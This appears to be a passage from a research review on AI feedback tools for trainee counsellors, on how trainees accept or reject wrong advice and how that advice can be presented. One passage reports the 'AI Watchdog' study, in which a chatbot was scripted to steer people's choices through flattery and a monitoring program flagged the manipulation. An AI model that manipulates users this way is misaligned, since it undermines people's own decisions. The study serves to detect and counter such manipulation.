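People also defer to mistaken humans. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributing it to either an AI system or a human expert, and diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A trainee can presumably also pick up a bad habit from a confident supervisor. Unlike a supervisor, though, a coaching tool may comment on every reply, often with nobody else in the room.

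### Evidence from mental health

Psychiatrists may be better at spotting a bad recommendation than a missing fact. Researchers in Canada gave psychiatrists, most of them still residents, four sets of notes about an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Some recommendations were wrong, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, and some summaries left out important details, such as side effects. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and wrong ones 1.80. The gap was much smaller for summaries, with complete ones rated 3.60 and incomplete ones 2.95. The comparison is rough because the questions about summaries differed from those about recommendations, but it fits what happened with the unmarked cancers.

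The researchers told half of the psychiatrists that the material came from AI and the other half that a psychiatrist had written it. Correct recommendations scored 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the human one, but the label made no clear difference to the scores of wrong recommendations. Distrust of AI lowered the psychiatrists' opinion of good advice and did little to help them identify bad advice. In an earlier experiment, psychiatrists chose worse treatments after seeing wrong antidepressant recommendations, even though they rated those recommendations as less useful.

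In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health professionals and psychology students who received assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently someone needs care, and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation if it matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it didn't match. This tendency protects people only if their first judgement is right; otherwise it entrenches their error. A trainee who believes that quick reassurance is kind will probably welcome a tool's praise for offering it.

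Novices may also lack the confidence to argue with software's feedback. Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, had 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors hold mock sessions of motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. Software then scored the sessions on qualities such as empathy. In interviews, the novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they looked objective, while the experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own view of the session. The scores contained no planted errors, so the experienced counsellors may sometimes have been objecting to fair criticism. The groups were tiny and the software predates language models, but novices who haven't formed their own view of a session still have little to compare a score with.

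The best evidence that trainees can recognise bad advice comes from the randomised study of 94 novice counsellors introduced earlier, in which some participants rejected advice for good reasons. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 16 participants who had received CARE's feedback, choosing eight who had found it very helpful and eight who had found it less so. The participants were recruited online and had relevant study behind them and less than a year of counselling-related experience, but they were not supervised trainees.

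The trainees were good at catching errors that they could check against the text in front of them. One rejected a criticism that they had assumed the client's feelings, because the client had stated those feelings. Another saw that the suggested alternative was "just different words" for what they had already written. A third noticed that one comment recommended something the previous comment had advised against. Finding these errors required no clinical knowledge.

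Others relied on their own judgement of the client. One had asked a deliberately vague question about "a trip", hoping that the client would bring up drugs himself, and stood by it despite the tool's negative feedback. Another drew on experience of substance-use work, which most novices don't have, and thought the feedback was unsuitable for a high-risk case. The tool kept recommending empathy, an emphasis this participant called "a little scary". They thought that concern should shift to the client's family and would have called child protection services.

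Some decisions are harder to score. One participant suggested that the client speak to a religious leader, and stood by the suggestion despite the feedback because the simulated client had responded openly. That is a weak reason if simulated clients are too agreeable. Another participant thought their reflection was fine until they read the tool's more polished version and began to doubt their own. If the original was the better reply for that client, abandoning it because of this doubt would lower RSR.

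Louie and colleagues did not have experts check whether the rejected advice was bad. Participants also could not tell interviewers about errors they had missed, which are the ones that matter here. The researchers excluded suicidal thoughts from the practice cases, so the study can't show whether these novices would have noticed a missing question about suicide.

Converse and colleagues surveyed their students at the end of the second course, asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they could tell when to disregard wrong or nonsensical feedback from the AI. The article does not report their answers, and it describes the relevant supplement as the questionnaire itself. The answers would have shown how confident the students were, but not how many errors they could catch.

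Confidence is a poor guide to skill in this field. When Louie and colleagues compared novices' ratings of their own skills with their measured performance, the weakest quarter overestimated themselves the most. Random error in the scores would produce part of this pattern, because people who score low by bad luck will look overconfident. Still, neither practice alone nor practice with feedback reliably brought self-ratings closer to performance. A programme that wants to know whether its trainees can spot bad advice will therefore have to test them. No published study appears to have deliberately given trainee counsellors bad advice to see whether they notice it.

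### Why the medical results transfer only in part

A dermatology question has one right answer, so researchers can count how often a physician abandoned it, but there is rarely a single right reply in counselling. In the study by Louie and colleagues, three experienced clinicians labelled 370 replies, looked at each other's labels where they disagreed, and then labelled the replies again. Even then, any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time on whether a reply made strong use of questions, and about as often on validation. A trainee who swaps one decent reply for another has done nothing wrong, and RAIR and RSR do not cover such cases.

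They also don't account for advice that is only partly right. The alternative that Paul received had a good first half, a bad second half and a serious omission. Accepting all of it would be over-reliance, and rejecting all of it would be under-reliance. The best response was to keep the opening and add a question that wasn't in the advice, whereas the physicians who used CORA only had to choose between answers.

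Trainees also differ from doctors in that their purpose is to learn, so they can benefit even from advice they reject, by working out why they reject it. One of the novices told Louie and colleagues that the feedback prompted reflection even when the novice disagreed with it.

Figures from medicine, such as 65% or 20%, are therefore not a safe guide to how many of their right answers trainee counsellors will keep. Trainees have less knowledge to draw on than dermatologists, which should make them easier to mislead, but the California students were fairly sceptical of AI to begin with. Two broader findings depend less on the subject and so seem likely to hold for counselling: experience gives partial protection, and omissions are harder to notice than bad proposals.

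### A test with planted errors

A programme can measure how well its own trainees recognise bad advice in an afternoon. Supervisors might write 24 short exchanges, each ending with a client's statement and two possible replies. One reply is acceptable. So that there is a right answer, the other has a fault that nearly all clinicians would recognise, such as reassuring someone who has just hinted at suicide, or telling a woman with a violent partner to go home and confront him. Three supervisors independently choose the better reply, and the programme drops any exchange on which they disagree.

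The supervisors then prepare two pieces of advice for each exchange, in the style of the coaching tool. One recommends the better reply and the other recommends the worse reply with a plausible reason, ideally adapted from real mistakes by the tool. The test runs as follows:

1. The trainee reads the exchange, chooses a reply and commits to the choice.
2. The trainee reads the advice, which is sound for 14 exchanges and wrong for six. For the remaining four there is no advice, only an invitation to think again.
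3. The trainee chooses again and writes a sentence explaining why.
4. On the same day, a supervisor goes through every planted error with the group, so that nobody goes home having learned it.

Different trainees should get the wrong advice on different exchanges, because otherwise the six exchanges with wrong advice might also be the hardest. The four exchanges without advice show how often people change their minds anyway, which Chanda and colleagues could not separate from the effect of CORA. Trainees should know from the start of the course that some exercises contain deliberate errors, but not which exercises, because people read more carefully than usual when they expect an error.

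Suppose that 20 trainees take the test. They receive wrong advice 120 times, including 90 times when their first choice was right. They keep that choice in 54 of the 90 cases and abandon it in 36, so RSR is 60%. They receive sound advice 280 times, including 70 times when their first choice was wrong. They switch to the right choice in 28 of the 70 cases, so RAIR is 40%.

The tool may still do more good than harm, because the test contains far more errors than normal use should. If the real tool were wrong in 5 out of 100 replies and trainees behaved as they did in the test, it would correct between nine and ten bad choices per 100 and turn one or two good ones into bad ones. Trainees would probably be less alert when errors were so rare, so the number of good choices lost could be higher. Whether the tool is worth using depends on which good choices are lost. If they mostly involve clients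 at risk of suicide, asking nine better questions about a client's week at work would not make up for them.

The programme should therefore count exchanges about risk separately. It should not grade individuals on the result, because each trainee sees only six pieces of wrong advice. Even with 48 decisions, the RSR that Chanda and colleagues calculated had a plausible range of 51% to 78%.

Choosing between two replies can't test whether trainees notice what advice leaves out, so a second, shorter part is worth adding. Each trainee writes a reply to a statement like Denise's, reads otherwise sensible feedback that never mentions suicide, and writes a final version. A comparison group gets the same feedback with that point included. Supervisors who don't know which group a final version came from then mark only whether it asks about suicide, so they don't need to agree on the ideal reply.

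An exercise of this kind fits into an ordinary course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students on automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated advice. The pilot combined an introductory lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise.

Under-reliance needs as much attention as over-reliance, because a few visible errors can turn people against a tool, and a volunteer with no supervisor who rejects good advice may get no other correction. *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field evaluation of AI support for counsellors who work by email, found that errors quickly undermined the counsellors' trust in it. Converse and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the transcripts led students to discount more of CARE's feedback than the mistakes justified. Overconfidence may have the same effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023)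 concluded that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

The test could make trainees too suspicious, since it ends with a supervisor showing them how often they were fooled. Repeating it a few weeks later with new exchanges would help show whether this has happened. If RSR has risen and RAIR has held steady, the trainees have become better at recognising bad advice, but if RAIR has dropped, they may just be ignoring the tool more often.

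## How should advice be presented so that trainees weigh it?

If trainees accept too much bad advice, a programme can teach them more about errors or change how the tool presents its advice. Developers can add a warning, soften the wording, explain the advice, show it earlier or later, or make trainees do something before they accept it. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on doctors, students and online volunteers. In counselling, the best evidence comes from the California programme, where Louie and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing a practice session.

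### A notice that the advice may be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to classify invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

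When the AI was wrong, students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read "80% correct" and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information was statistically clear, and only in the later part of the task. The warning didn't discourage students from following good advice, since all groups did about equally well when the AI was right.

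The students then classified more samples without the AI. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy still repeated its mistake 19% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had read "20% wrong", though this difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistake. But in a third experiment, people who received the warning still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

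Anyone who compared the two colours could easily see these errors, so a warning only had to make people look again. But Paul could reread the advice about Denise several times and still not notice the missing question about suicide. Knowing how often a tool is wrong also doesn't tell a trainee which advice to doubt. The students who read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they had still followed its bad advice.

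A notice that appears only next to suspect advice makes people less likely to follow it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer their choices, for instance by flattery. For some participants, a second program monitored the chat and displayed a notice when it detected manipulation. These participants went along with the steering in 53.7% of decisions, compared with 71.7% for people who saw no notice. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no statistically clear effect on their choices, which suggests that Paul's consent form may not work well.

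A coaching tool can't easily copy this design, because software that could reliably recognise bad advice could withhold it. Known gaps are an exception. CARE's feedback model doesn't assess risk, so the developer could display "This feedback does not cover suicide risk" whenever a client's words suggest danger. The software would only have to detect a possible hint of danger, and a false alarm in a practice session would do little harm.

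### Wording that sounds unsure

Readers may not notice tentative wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. Participants rated how confident the answers sounded, and among the ten accurate ones, the firmly worded answers averaged 5.39 out of 7 and the tentatively worded ones 5.33. One inaccurate answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

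Disclaimers made no consistent difference either. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and 41% to 88% without one. The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently and everyone read the answers in the same order.

A controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues, listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), is more encouraging. Participants answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine that sometimes expressed doubt. When the doubt was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with the AI less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

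Doubtful wording can help people tell good advice from bad only if it appears more often with bad advice. The model that Chaszczewicz and colleagues built words every criticism gently, whether or not its advice is sound. A developer could instead have the model generate several pieces of feedback on the same reply and express doubt only when they conflict. This method would still miss any fault that all the pieces share, such as failing to mention suicide.

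Whether advice gives an instruction or an observation may matter more than how sure it sounds. In the 2022 experiment *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were supposed to call the police only if the man in crisis might turn violent. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they called the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

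A coaching tool could likewise point out that Paul reassured Denise before asking what she meant, and leave him to find a better reply. But a novice who has never heard a good reflection may need an example, which the tool could show after the trainee has tried again.

### Explanations

Explanations give trainees something to check, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from the AI led people to accept more of its wrong suggestions, but highlighting in the text had no clear effect.

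The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

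| What the radiologist saw | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis.

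Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage was no longer statistically clear when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The list did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. A coaching tool that offers several replies could have the same effect. If Paul saw three polished answers to Denise and none included a question about suicide, he would have even less reason to think of asking.

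For a coaching tool, the safest explanation is probably one the trainee can check against the conversation. The novices in Louie and colleagues' earlier study caught errors when the client's words contradicted the feedback. If a comment quotes "wasn't around", Paul can go back to what Denise said, but he can't check a general remark about the value of empathy that way.

### Before or after the trainee answers

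Advice tends to have more influence when people haven't yet formed a view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physician had a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. This favours giving advice early when it is usually right and a patient's health is at stake. In training, however, there is reason to wait, because trainees who get advice early miss the thinking they are there to practise and have no answer of their own to compare it with.

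Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Helping the Helper*, describe the other CARE, a tool that gives live suggestions to volunteers from 7 Cups, an online peer-support platform. They first released the work in 2023, and the tool runs on language models older than ChatGPT. While a volunteer chats with a practice client, a panel shows a suitable counselling strategy and up to three replies to use or edit. Hsu and colleagues found the tool especially helpful to novices in difficult situations.

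The peer counsellors also noticed false information in some of the suggestions. This is encouraging, but false statements are easier to notice than omissions, and the counsellors were only practising. Hsu and colleagues restricted the tool to simulated settings so that no real client would depend on a counsellor catching a mistake.

Live suggestions are also easier to accept than to reject. Paul can use a suggested reply almost immediately, but to reject it he has to write his own while Denise waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A live tool can reduce this problem by commenting only after the trainee has drafted a reply, so that the trainee has something to send if the advice is bad.

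Feedback after the session goes further, because the trainee has answered every message before any advice appears.

### Making people think before they accept

Committing to an answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Other forms impose a wait or show the advice only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. All three included the AI's explanations, and people accepted wrong advice less often with them than when they simply saw a recommendation and its explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

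*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the same designs also made people follow less of the correct advice, and that they did no better than people without AI. In the terms used earlier, cognitive forcing raised RSR but lowered RAIR. Losing good advice is a serious drawback for a volunteer with no supervisor.

Newer results are less favourable. In *AI Watchdog*, notices alone helped participants resist the chatbot, but participants who also had to write a short response to each notice were not clearly better at resisting it than those who saw no notices. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* also summarises a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not protect 373 participants from a biased AI.

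The choice of question seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people check AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People missed the fewest errors when the interface showed questions about the AI's assumptions and the most when it showed "what if" questions. That was the only statistically clear difference in missed errors between the types of question, and it comes from writing tasks. Still, asking himself what the suggested reply assumes about Denise may help Paul notice that it treats her as a burden.

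People also tend to dislike designs that make them think. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, participants disliked the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, though professionals may accept more effort when the stakes are high. Students on a course have more reason to make that effort than someone booking a hotel, but the California trial suggests that many will still skip the exercise.

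### The California trial

In the second California course, 25 doctoral students practised with simulated patients over five weeks. They decided when to practise and completed 171 sessions in all. After each session, CARE randomly assigned the student one of four review activities, with equal probability. In this design, called a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise the same people many times instead of assigning each person to one group. It yields more information from a small class because every session is another chance to compare the activities.

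The activities differed in whether students saw AI feedback and in whether they reflected on the whole session or on individual replies. When reflecting on the whole session, students answered two questions, about what had been difficult and what they would change. When reflecting on individual replies, they worked through three steps that Louie and colleagues call Intention, Impact and Revision. The table paraphrases the questions.

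| Step | Without AI feedback | With AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What were you trying to do with this reply? | What are the important differences between your reply and the alternative? |
| Impact | How may your reply have affected what the patient said next? | Would the patient have reacted differently to the alternative, and would that have helped? |
| Revision | Would you keep your reply or change it? | How would you reply now? |

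With AI feedback, students saw their own reply and the AI's alternative side by side. After each review, they rated from 1 to 7 how valuable the practice had been and whether they had gained useful insights. Louie and colleagues averaged the two ratings to measure perceived learning.

| Review activity | Perceived learning | Difference from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no AI feedback (baseline) | 4.61 | – |
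| Individual replies, no AI feedback | 4.06 | −0.55 (−2.18 to +1.08) |
| Whole session, AI feedback | 4.66 | +0.05 (−0.91 to +1.02) |
| Individual replies, AI feedback | 5.90 | +1.29 (+0.29 to +2.29) |

Only AI feedback combined with reflection on individual replies clearly raised perceived learning. AI feedback made almost no difference when students reflected on the session as a whole. Louie and colleagues write that combining feedback with reflection on individual replies significantly outperformed all the other activities, but the published tests compare each activity only with the baseline.

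A software fault affected the baseline, whole-session reflection, on 48% of the occasions when CARE assigned it, and students did not always see the questions. The main analysis leaves out the affected sessions. Including them reduced the gain from 1.29 to 1.00, which was still statistically clear. Students rated only 91 of the 171 practices, and those who disliked an activity may have been less likely to rate it.

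Students completed written reflections on individual replies in only 16 of 88 sessions, and on the whole session in only 1 of 48. Many of the students who rated the combined activity highly had therefore probably not finished it. Their ratings may be due more to seeing the two replies side by side than to answering the questions.

When students rewrote their replies, most moved towards the AI's version. With AI feedback, 10 of 17 replies merged the student's wording with the AI's, 5 copied the AI's and 2 stayed unchanged. Without AI feedback, students changed 5 of 10 replies. In the final survey, 6 of the 10 students who reported using the combined activity liked being able to engage critically with the feedback instead of treating it as a gold standard.

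Louie and colleagues conclude that the exercise succeeded in presenting the AI's suggestion as one perspective among many. The survey answers partly support this, and the merged replies show that most students did more than copy. But students can merge the two replies without weighing the AI's advice. Paul could blend his own reply with the tool's, keep the question about making life easier for the sister, and end up with a reply worse than either. The trial did not measure whether the AI's suggestions were good, or whether the parts that students rejected were bad.

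The questions may also have encouraged students to change their replies. Without AI feedback, the last question offered the choice of keeping the reply, but with AI feedback it only asked how the student would respond now. This difference could explain part of the fall in replies kept, from 5 out of 10 to 2 out of 17. The AI version also did not include a question about what the student had been trying to do, although the step is called Intention, so students compared the two replies without first stating a purpose to judge them by.

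CARE may also have left misplaced praise unchecked. It used the feedback model's scores to choose which replies students reflected on, and probably chose the lowest-scoring ones. If so, a poor reply with a high score would never come up for comparison.

There is no evidence that the combined activity improved students' skill in the next practice session. One of the labelling models described earlier estimated how often students asked strong questions, and its estimate was 0.36 after the baseline activity and 0.13 lower after the combined one. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were arguing with the AI's advice and trying other approaches. Students may equally have imitated the AI's preference for empathic statements, or the result may be due to chance, since the researchers tested four skills after three activities. The published estimates for empathy and reflections are identical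 in every digit, so one set is probably a copying error.

The trial gives decent support for showing the two replies side by side, which students valued. It is still unknown whether this makes them better at rejecting bad advice. A programme could find out by giving the planted-error test described earlier to two groups, one with the comparison exercise and one without.

### Sample wording for a coaching tool

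The wording below is an illustration, written for Paul's practice session with Denise. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the error figure is invented.

| Moment | Text on the screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the session, before any feedback | "What were you trying to do with this reply? Did Denise say anything that might hint at suicide or other danger? Copy her words here." | Paul commits to a view first, and the question about danger appears even if the AI has missed the hint. |
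| Above the feedback | "Supervisors found a serious fault in 6 of the last 100 comments they checked. This feedback does not assess suicide risk." | The notice gives the share of errors and names a known gap. |
| The feedback | "Denise said she sometimes thinks it would be easier if she 'just wasn't around'. You reassured her before finding out what she meant." | The comment describes what happened and quotes words that Paul can check. |
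| Next to the AI's alternative reply | "What does this reply assume about Denise? What does it leave out?" | Paul looks for faults in the suggestion as well as in his own reply. |
| The decision | "Keep my reply", "Write a new one" or "Ask a supervisor" | Keeping his own reply is an explicit choice, and no button copies the AI's. |

The tool should ask these questions about two or three replies per session, because students will skip a longer exercise. At least one of these should be a reply that the AI praised. If no supervisor is available, the last button should send the exchange to someone who will answer within a stated time, or the developer should leave the button out.

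Little of this would work on a live helpline, because Denise would be waiting while Paul filled in boxes. The tool could instead let him draft his reply and then show one line beside it: "She may be hinting at suicide. Have you asked her directly?"

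## Do trainees become better counsellors by using the advice?

Experiments show that AI feedback can change how novices reply in a practice conversation a few minutes later, mainly by making their replies more empathic. Researchers have not yet shown that the change lasts for months or that clients benefit.

### Practice with and without feedback

Louie and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, a randomised study of 94 novices, which used a typed version of CARE. Each participant attended one 75-minute session on Zoom. After a short tutorial, they chatted for ten minutes with a simulated client, a man who felt lonely after the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. Only half of the participants could read CARE's feedback during this practice. Finally, everyone spent ten minutes, without feedback, with a young client who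 had low self-esteem.

Software labelled the replies in the first and last conversations. The table shows the change in each label's share of replies, in percentage points, with the effect size *d* in brackets. The effect size is a difference divided by the typical spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Label | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
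|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The two groups clearly differed only on empathy. A *d* of 0.72 means the average person with feedback did better than about three-quarters of those without it. In a conversation with a dozen replies, 15 points is about two more replies with strong empathy.

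Louie and colleagues also report that feedback improved reflections and questions, with effect sizes of 0.32 to 0.39 according to their text, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each gain is less than one extra reply in a dozen, the other group also improved slightly, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Judging by the published p-values, neither gain remains significant after the correction they describe for their 21 planned comparisons. However, an experiment with about 47 people per group can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.6 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

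The fall in empathy doesn't prove that practice alone does harm. The last client was less open about feelings than the first, which encouraged everyone to ask more questions and show less empathy. Louie and colleagues also note that the simulated clients resisted suggestions but did not respond differently to empathy. Participants therefore had a reason to make fewer poor suggestions even without feedback, but only the feedback gave them a reason to keep showing empathy.

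Every participant practised with AI, so the study can't show whether CARE teaches more than a classmate would in the same time. Louie and colleagues note that the gains in reflections and questions are similar to those another study found for human supervision of role-plays (effect sizes of 0.29 to 0.49). But human observers rated the skills in that study, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

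Changes in confidence did not match changes in measured skill. Among those who practised alone, confidence in listening, restating and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, even though their empathy had fallen and their reflections and questions had hardly changed. On average, they went from underrating these skills by 11.6 percentile points to overrating them by 5.7. The feedback group's confidence in the same skills rose by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. A programme that asked trainees how confident they felt would have found no clear difference between the two groups.

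### What remained after the feedback stopped

*Development and Evaluation of ClientBot* (Tanana, Soma and colleagues, 2019), an older experiment, measured what people did after feedback ended. The 151 participants, recruited online, were not therapists. The simulated client predates today's language models and sometimes gave irrelevant answers, and 73% of participants found it tedious.

Everyone read the same introduction to open questions and reflections, then practised each skill with ClientBot. For one group, the program also monitored their replies and prompted them, with examples, if they used the skill too little. The exercise took about 20 minutes. The table gives the share of participants' statements that were reflections.

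| Stage | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Practising reflections | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Practising both skills | 15.8% | 9.3% |
| Last five minutes, feedback off for everyone | 14.1% | 8.0% |
| Replies to five set statements afterwards | 34.6% | 18.2% |

The feedback group kept much of its lead after the feedback stopped. A simulated client might respond to a reflection in a way that invites another, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. But everyone also answered the same five set statements, and the feedback group still used almost twice as many reflections.

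Feedback did not have the same lasting effect on open questions. They made up 30.4% of statements during practice with feedback and 22.4% without it, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last five minutes. Tanana and colleagues suggest that open questions are easier to learn than reflections because people can begin them with "How" or "What", so a short explanation may be enough. A reflection requires people to work out what the client means.

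These results cover only minutes. Tanana and colleagues warn that training which quickly improves performance may do much less for retention or for skill in a real session. In the California trial, Louie and colleagues found no clear gain even in the next practice session. Strong questions also became less common after the activity that students valued most.

### Studies with students and trainees

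Studies of trainee therapists are fewer and mostly weaker. Da Silva and colleagues describe one by Young and colleagues (2026), in which psychotherapy trainees who received AI feedback improved more than earlier cohorts at delivering cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Other changes to the course could explain the difference. The sessions were role-plays, and AI both gave the feedback and scored the skills.

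Da Silva and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Jeong and colleagues, in which trainee counsellors practised with a chatbot and then either received AI feedback or reviewed their own work. Confidence rose and anxiety fell. Confidence changed differently in the two groups, but direct comparisons between them were not statistically clear after correction for multiple tests. Even a clear difference in confidence would be weak evidence of a difference in skill. In a trial of trauma therapy that da Silva and colleagues cite, therapists became more confident, but their confidence was unrelated to independent raters' judgments of their competence.

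Watching videos can raise trainees' confidence as much as practising with simulated patients and receiving AI feedback. Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, randomly assigned 87 psychology students and psychotherapy trainees in Germany and Britain to two groups. One group held four spoken sessions with simulated patients and received AI scores on their interviewing techniques. The other watched four role-play videos from YouTube. Both groups came to feel more competent and less insecure, and the simulation group gained no more than the video group. Cecil and colleagues measured only participants' views of their own abilities, so the simulation may have taught skills that the questionnaires missed.

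Some evidence suggests that using the advice could make trainees better counsellors. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) assessed how people communicated and found that personal feedback from an AI coach worked better than video instruction on four of six measures. Only 21.6% of those with the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, though almost nobody became reliably worse.

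Trainees' preference for AI feedback isn't evidence that they learn more from it. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), a study of people learning to lead group discussions, participants who received AI feedback used facilitation techniques about as well as those who practised without it, yet nearly all of them preferred to have the feedback. That preference may still matter to a programme whose volunteers would otherwise stop practising.

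### When the same criteria teach and grade

Most of the gains were measured by software similar to the software that gave the advice. In the ClientBot experiment, the same classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) triggered the feedback and scored the results. It was trained on transcripts labelled by human raters, and its labels matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. But it counted reflections without measuring whether they helped the client.

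Louie and colleagues scored their 94 novices with the labelling classifiers described earlier. These are separate from the feedback model, but most of their training examples were also used to train it. If the two annotators valued warm phrases too highly, the feedback model would recommend such phrases and the classifiers would give trainees higher scores for using them, whether or not the trainees had become better counsellors.

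The gain in empathy is probably not just an effect of this circularity. The empathy classifier was right 81% of the time on a test set that included the 370 replies labelled by three other clinicians. This reasonably supports the classifier, but the comparison between the groups still relies on its labels, not the clinicians'.

The problem is greater in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026), where 43 novice counsellors answered clients who resisted help. In the second phase, 22 of them received AI scores and explanations for their earlier replies, and they improved much more than the other 21. But the project's own model scored the outcome, and the 22 had its comments to guide them, so the result may only show that people can follow instructions from the software that grades them.

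Because CARE doesn't assess questions about suicide, Paul's scores could rise every week for a month while he gets no better at responding to someone like Denise. A classifier trained on the same criteria would also rate him as improving.

Evidence about real clients could settle whether the criteria are right, but there is hardly any. Da Silva and colleagues reviewed 73 sources from a search that ran until May 2026. One described a university clinic where clients' depression and anxiety fell while supervisors used AI support. The clients were also receiving therapy and their therapists had human supervision, so nobody can tell what the AI contributed. No study in the review shows that clients did better because their counsellor had trained with an AI coaching tool.

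Some research has moved into clinics. The University of Pennsylvania's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, a project with the software company Lyssn, tests AI feedback for therapists in community mental health. The plan was to begin with ten therapists and two supervisors at one clinic, and the registry lists the project as completed. Studying therapists with their own clients is a better test than studying online volunteers, provided that a person rather than Lyssn's software judges the results.

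### How bad advice could become a habit

The doctoral student quoted by Converse and colleagues noticed that they had learned to aim for "positive feedback from CARE". Other trainees may not notice, because getting positive feedback looks like progress. A trainee tries a phrase, gets positive feedback and uses it again, until after enough sessions it comes without much thought.

No study has followed bad advice from a coaching tool to a real client, but there is evidence for parts of this process. While ClientBot was giving feedback on reflections, people used more reflections but fewer open questions, which are also useful. Open questions fell to 11% of their statements, compared with 15.6% in the group without feedback. That was a sensible response to a short exercise, but it could become a problem if a tool checked the same few skills for a whole course.

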